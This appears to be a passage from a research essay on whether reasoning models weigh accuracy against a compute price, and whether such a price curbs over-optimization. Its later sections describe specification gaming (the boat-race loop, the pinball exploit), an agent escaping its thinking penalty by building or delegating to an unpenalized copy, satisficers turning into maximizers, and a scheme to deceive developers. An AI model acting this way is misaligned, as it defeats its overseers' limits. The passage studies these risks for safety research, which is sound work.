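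Zhou and colleagues also explain why graphs of accuracy against length can make long reasoning look harmful. Such graphs often include only the chains that are still running at each length. If four chains are running, three of them with the right answer, and two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75 to 50 percent, although no chain has changed its answer.

They separated the two effects by following the same chains over time. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy among chains still running fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changes in answers raised it by 8.5 points, while the loss of finished chains lowered it by 16.8. In the other five models they tested, accuracy also fell only because of which chains remained. The result may also apply to a graph by Caldarella and colleagues, in which the chance of still being right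 after a first right answer falls to about 20 percent over roughly 100 further steps. If finished chains drop out of that graph, part of the fall reflects which questions lead to long reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues measured harmful overthinking directly by taking 379 places in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning where it had a right answer and generating four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to an average of 96.4 percent. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the places, and most of the losses came from a few problems. An oracle that could stop every 512 tokens improved accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a larger one. The difference from the earlier oracle studies is probably due partly to the spacing, since an oracle with fewer chances to stop is less likely to stop on a lucky right answer, but the models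 and tests also differed.

None of the practical stopping rules they tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. One rule, which stopped when successive answers agreed, reduced the smaller model's average from 2,808 to 1,625 tokens but lowered its accuracy from 77.3 to 65.5 percent. It would beat the model's own stopping only under a penalty above about 0.10 per 1,000 tokens, nearly three times the additive penalty that Lee and colleagues used in training. This is modest evidence that the models' ordinary stopping is reasonable in the behavioral sense, although Zhang and colleagues did find savings with a different model and a better source of information.

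The same models also recovered well from misleading text. At 90 points where the model had a right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence that called an earlier step mistaken and presented a wrong answer as correct. The model was right only 32.2 percent of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6 percent of the time when allowed to continue, close to the 94.4 percent it reached without the insertion. A rule that stopped after a fixed amount of text might have ended the reasoning before the model recovered. This is some evidence of control in Demski's sense, because the model returned to its earlier answer after being pushed away from it, but it isn't evidence that the model weighed the benefit of recovering against a compute price.

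### Whether there was a price to optimize

Most of this evidence is limited because many of these models are not known to have been trained with a compute price. Without one in training, wasting tokens is not a failure to optimize a priced objective.

Zhang and colleagues ran their stopping test on a model that had learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1. Song and colleagues report that most of their models (the smaller Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning) also learned from examples of reasoning, and that only Qwen3-32B went through reinforcement learning. The two main models in Zhou and colleagues' study learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 too. Imitation training makes each token of an example more probable, including the token that ends the reasoning, and its loss has no term for computation.

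An imitator could still pick up the effects of a compute price from a teacher trained with one, but it may copy them badly. Hu and Wang cite an earlier finding that imitation lowered the average correlation between a model's reasoning length and the time people need for the same problems, from 0.64 in the teachers to 0.34 in the imitators. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers of the strongest models in the exam study first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning and then taught the final models to match them. If the specialists' rewards included a length penalty, the final models would have learned its effects only indirectly.

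Without a compute price, overthinking lowers the score only when it is harmful, not when it is merely verbose. Zhou and colleagues' models often continued after reaching a right answer but seldom lost it, which is roughly what one would expect if the teacher's training had rewarded accuracy and ignored length. The waste that Zhang and colleagues measured is therefore good evidence that the model does not maximize accuracy minus a compute price, but poor evidence that it fails to maximize its training objective.

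This objection applies less to the exam study, because the compute price came from the shared budget and the prompt stated the goal. A system pursuing that goal would have had reason to ration its tokens regardless of what its training had penalized. But following a prompt is different from pursuing a training objective, so a failure to ration tokens does not show that training with a compute price would fail to produce a maximizer.

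### Models trained to limit their reasoning

Models trained with a length penalty or limit provide a more relevant test. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), the penalty applied only beyond a chosen token budget. Lowering this budget to 512 tokens roughly halved reasoning length and reduced accuracy on a test of paired decisions to 52.9 percent. Removing the penalty raised accuracy to 61.7 percent but made the reasoning 40 percent longer, and about a third of the outputs failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. With a budget of 3,072 tokens, only about a tenth failed to finish. Training therefore responded to the penalty, which supports the historical sense and, to some extent, the behavioral one. But each figure comes from a separately trained model, so the evidence has the same limit as Graves's addition experiment.

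Trained models can keep behaving as though a limit still applies after developers relax it. Yang and colleagues' models kept writing briefly when problems no longer had to share a window, which somewhat reduced the smaller model's accuracy. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which training with a fixed budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the gains from longer reasoning. A model that weighed expected gain against the current scarcity of tokens would have used the extra room where it helped. These results are evidence against that version of the internal sense, but they are compatible with a model that had stored the old price.

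Caldarella and colleagues tested DualMind-VLM, a model trained to choose whether to reason before answering. It wrote less than half as much as VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged reasoning, and was nearly as accurate (66.3 percent compared with 66.6). It also lost right answers somewhat less often. This is evidence for the behavioral sense, though the two models may differ in other ways that affect the comparison.

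### Harder and unanswerable questions

PonderNet succeeded on lists harder than any in its training, which shows that a learned stopping rule can extend to unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for reasoning models is more mixed.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study which found that models can distinguish simple from complex problems in their early layers and vary how much they reflect accordingly. Another study in the survey found that the length of the reasoning often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, rather than on how much computation it needs. One would expect this second result from the cue network.

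A third study in the survey found that models reason for longer as problems become more complex, but reason less on the most complex problems, even when plenty of tokens remain. Hu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a limited ability to apply an algorithm consistently. Shorter reasoning might also be sensible, because an optimal searcher gives up early when further work has little chance of success. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to make the models continue and measure whether accuracy improves.

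Questions with missing information are a cleaner test because nobody can answer them. A network that compares gain with a compute price would stop early, while one that waits until it is confident would keep going. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier paper on reasoning models, and its title gives the result: *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025). Longer reasoning on these questions fits a confidence rule better, but this too is evidence against a priced objective only for models whose training included a price.

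## Whether a price on computation limits over-optimization

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists cases in which AI systems have exploited gaps in their objectives, the worry described at the start. A program playing a boat-racing game drove in a circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve a fast walk grew large legs and fell over.

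A stronger search accepts only higher-scoring options, and errors in the measure tend to account for a larger share of higher scores. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimization, higher scores can start to go with worse outcomes, and that nobody can predict where this will begin. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. A compute price gives a system a reason to stop before it has found the highest-scoring option, so it might seem to provide such a limit.

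### Searching with a flawed score

Suppose a searcher draws options one at a time, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every option that scores above 0.999 is an exploit, a harmful option that scores well only because of an error in the measure. The searcher can't tell exploits from sound options and takes the first option that scores above its threshold. The table gives the optimal threshold at four prices per draw, calculated with the earlier formula for the reservation value.

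| Price per draw | Threshold | Average number of draws | Chance of choosing an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 100% |

Each draw has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being an exploit. A pickier searcher is more likely to end up with one because it rejects more of the sound options and none of the exploits.

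A system that weighs the current price against the expected gain therefore becomes more dangerous as the price of computation falls. Higher stakes have the same effect, as in the car lot example, so the price limits the system least when a lot depends on the result, which may also be when an exploit would do the most harm. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level of 0.8 has a 0.5 percent chance of choosing an exploit, whatever the price or the stakes.

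But a fixed aspiration level is not always safer. Suppose that on a harder task the sound options score no higher than 0.7, and one option in a thousand is an exploit that scores 1. The satisficer rejects every sound option and keeps drawing until it finds an exploit, which takes 1,000 draws on average. An optimal searcher who knows the distribution and pays 0.02 per draw accepts any option that scores at least about 0.53, and chooses an exploit only 0.4 percent of the time. At a price of 0.0002, it too would keep drawing until it found an exploit. A coding system that works until every test passes could have the satisficer's problem if one of the tests is wrong, because no correct program would pass them all. Simon's satisficer would be safer here, since its aspiration level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find.

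A trained network may also follow neither rule and stop out of habit, like the cue network. Suppose it draws five options when a request is short and fifty when it is long, then takes the best one. It chooses an exploit 0.5 percent of the time for short requests and 4.9 percent for long ones. Adding a long, irrelevant introduction to a short request therefore makes an exploit about ten times as likely. The reasoning models that hardly responded to point values in exams look more like this network than like systems that weigh current stakes. Such a network won't search harder when more is at stake, but it may search much harder than intended on unfamiliar inputs.

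Developers can change whichever rule a network has learned. When computation becomes cheaper, they have a reason to retrain the network with a lower compute price or a higher standard for "good enough". If a model has an effort setting, users can raise it without retraining.

### Charging an agent for thinking

The forum post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes penalizing thinking as a safety measure. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip. Its utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, can therefore penalize thinking. An agent that maximized this utility would stop looking for better plans once the expected improvement was smaller than the penalty for further thinking. The post calls this mild optimization, and cites adaptive computation time and PonderNet as evidence that developers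 can already penalize computation. Its main example, a slot machine that sells random numbers and pays out on the best one, is the same search problem as the one in the table.

The proposal has two other possible advantages. The agent still maximizes its full utility, so it may have no reason to rewrite itself as a different kind of agent. It might also shut itself down when further work isn't worth the computation. For example, an agent solving puzzles of increasing difficulty would check its answers until more checking wasn't worthwhile, and its best option would then be to stop computing.

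A commenter on the post asked why the agent wouldn't build a copy of itself without the penalty, since the penalty applies only to its own thinking. The post acknowledges this difficulty. A good penalty would have to count the thinking an agent delegates to other systems or to its successors, but not all the thinking people will do in the future. Length penalties for reasoning models have a similar gap. They count the tokens a model writes but not the computation done by a program it runs, so a few lines of code could start a search through millions of options. Graves found networks that took many steps while the penalty registered about one, which shows that training can find such gaps.

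The post's reply is that even a poor penalty might make the agent somewhat less likely to evade it by delegating its thinking. The penalty still applies to the agent's deliberation until it has delegated, so the agent takes the first action that is good enough. If many ordinary actions are good enough, that action probably won't be delegation.

This protection weakens as the agent makes more decisions. Suppose delegation is as rare as the exploits in the table, and the agent's threshold is 0.8. The agent then has a 0.5 percent chance of delegating at each decision, so its chance of delegating at least once is about 39 percent over 100 decisions and 99 percent over 1,000. Once it fully escapes the penalty, it goes back to unrestrained maximizing. A partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking, which makes further escapes easier to find, and according to the post, this could cause a sudden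 switch from satisficing to maximizing.

The calculation also assumes that the agent considers its options in random order. An agent that had learned that delegation is worthwhile would probably consider it early. The reply is therefore most convincing for agents that make few decisions and have no experience of delegating.

In practice, developers also can't easily separate the computation used to choose a plan from the computation used to carry it out. A general compute price would penalize both, and a price high enough to make the agent mild might also stop it from doing complicated work that people want. The post describes its arguments as rough and exploratory, and its writer doesn't expect a straightforward version of this approach to keep real agents mild.

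### Little thought, large effects

Even if an agent could not delegate, a decision that takes little computation can have large effects. A command that deletes a company's database is a few tokens long. Checking whether it is the right command takes more tokens, so a compute price can make a mistaken deletion more likely.

Exploits can also be easier to find than the intended solution. In the earlier programming example, returning the expected outputs may be simpler than solving the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make people smile. In a summary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, John Danaher explains that such a system might paralyze people's facial muscles because jokes are more laborious. In the search example, exploits were rare and every draw had the same price. But when an exploit takes less computation to find than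 any other solution, raising the price pushes the system toward it.

In other cases, the search has already happened during training. Carey describes an agent that learned, in a pinball game, to trap the ball between two bumpers so that it bounced indefinitely. The agent found this trick over many games of training and could then repeat it without further search. A halting network could likewise learn an exploit in training and then output it after a single step. A price on the network's steps does not limit the number of examples or updates used to train it, so over-optimization can still happen during training.

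The strongest argument for a compute price is that it could deter harmful plans that a system would have to work out while running. An elaborate scheme to deceive its developers might take a lot of reasoning, and a high enough price would outweigh what the system gains from it. I find this plausible for systems that can't delegate and haven't already learned the scheme. But the price depends only on how much computation the system uses. Two plans that each take 200 tokens to find are penalized equally, even if one edits a file and the other shuts down a hospital's network. To discourage the second plan, the objective would have to account for its effects, and people have found those hard to specify too.

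### Whether a satisficer would be safer

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) against preferring a system that really did satisfice, even though its standard would not rise with the stakes. His satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a given level. A maximizer of the same utility would do at least as well on average, so a satisficer that can rewrite itself can easily reach that level by becoming a maximizer.

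A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally wants an expected total of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the nine, which raises her expected total to nine. Another commenter pointed out that she could instead choose her whole strategy at the start. She would then not need to rewrite herself, but she would already be acting like a maximizer.

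The example depends on Sally falling short of her target as a satisficer. If she could reach it without changing, becoming a maximizer would be acceptable but no better than staying as she was. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless something reliably stops them from becoming maximizers. This conclusion seems too strong without an account of which acceptable action the agent would find first.

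Several commenters preferred to cap the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth have no value. This rules out some extreme gambles. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, whereas an agent with the capped utility would prefer a reliable nine. But Armstrong replies that this agent is still a maximizer, with a bounded utility function.

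Bostrom argues that even a bounded goal may not make an agent stop. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about his book, an agent whose only goal was to make ten paperclips would always gain something by becoming more certain that there were ten. A compute price solves part of this problem. If success is worth 1 and each check costs 0.0001, the agent should stop checking once another check would raise its expected chance of success by less than 0.0001. But the agent might also make millions of spare paperclips as insurance, and a compute price wouldn't discourage that, because the resources they use are wire and factories. One commenter on the post suggested also limiting the energy the agent could use and the area it could affect.

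Another option is to let the agent stop once it is 95 percent sure of success. In Danaher's summary for IEET, Bostrom replies that the agent may not reach 95 percent in a way that people would find sensible. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of arguments that rely on remote possibilities, but he allows that such possibilities may become likely for a very advanced AI.

These arguments don't apply to a network that can only compute a sum and halt. They are more relevant to AI agents that can write programs, start other agents and spend money. For those agents, an aspiration level determines which plans are acceptable, but not whether the first acceptable plan they find is modest.

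### Limiting selection directly

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how strongly an agent selects among its options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to those weights. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10 percent.

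No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as people following that distribution would. This guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

The searcher with a flawed score is also a quantilizer if it draws options at random from the base distribution. Taking the first option above 0.8 is the same as picking at random from the top fifth, so q is 0.2 and exploits become five times as likely as in a single draw. Unlike in Taylor's design, where q is fixed, an optimal searcher's q depends on the compute price. When the price falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, q falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and exploits become 50 times as likely as in a single draw.

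The table compares the chance of choosing an exploit in three of the cases above.

| Searcher | Even spread, price 0.02 | Even spread, price 0.0002 | Sound options at most 0.7, price 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal searcher | 0.5% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Satisficer with a level of 0.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Quantilizing also helps with Armstrong's objection. MIRI points out that building a maximizer may be an effective way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If people would hand a decision to a maximizer once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000.

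The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices in a row, a particular sequence of actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as if a person had made the choices. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results.

Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the measure. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when the measure may greatly overestimate how good an action is but can't underestimate it by more than a fixed amount. In the opposite case, either imitating people or maximizing the measure has a better guarantee. When the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

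He then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of people playing. The agents trained to maximize the scores exploited the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee should have applied. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximated the intended choice of actions, which may have reduced their performance.

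A more recent design, described in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), gives a satisficer a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. The agent has a set of acceptable expected results, which can cover several quantities at once. It looks for plans whose expected results fall within that set and chooses among them using separate criteria for safety and performance. The paper adds that such goals can arise even when the overall aim is to maximize something, because the top level of a complex system may assign limited subtasks to the levels below it. A network that stops at "good enough" could therefore be part of a larger system that maximizes.
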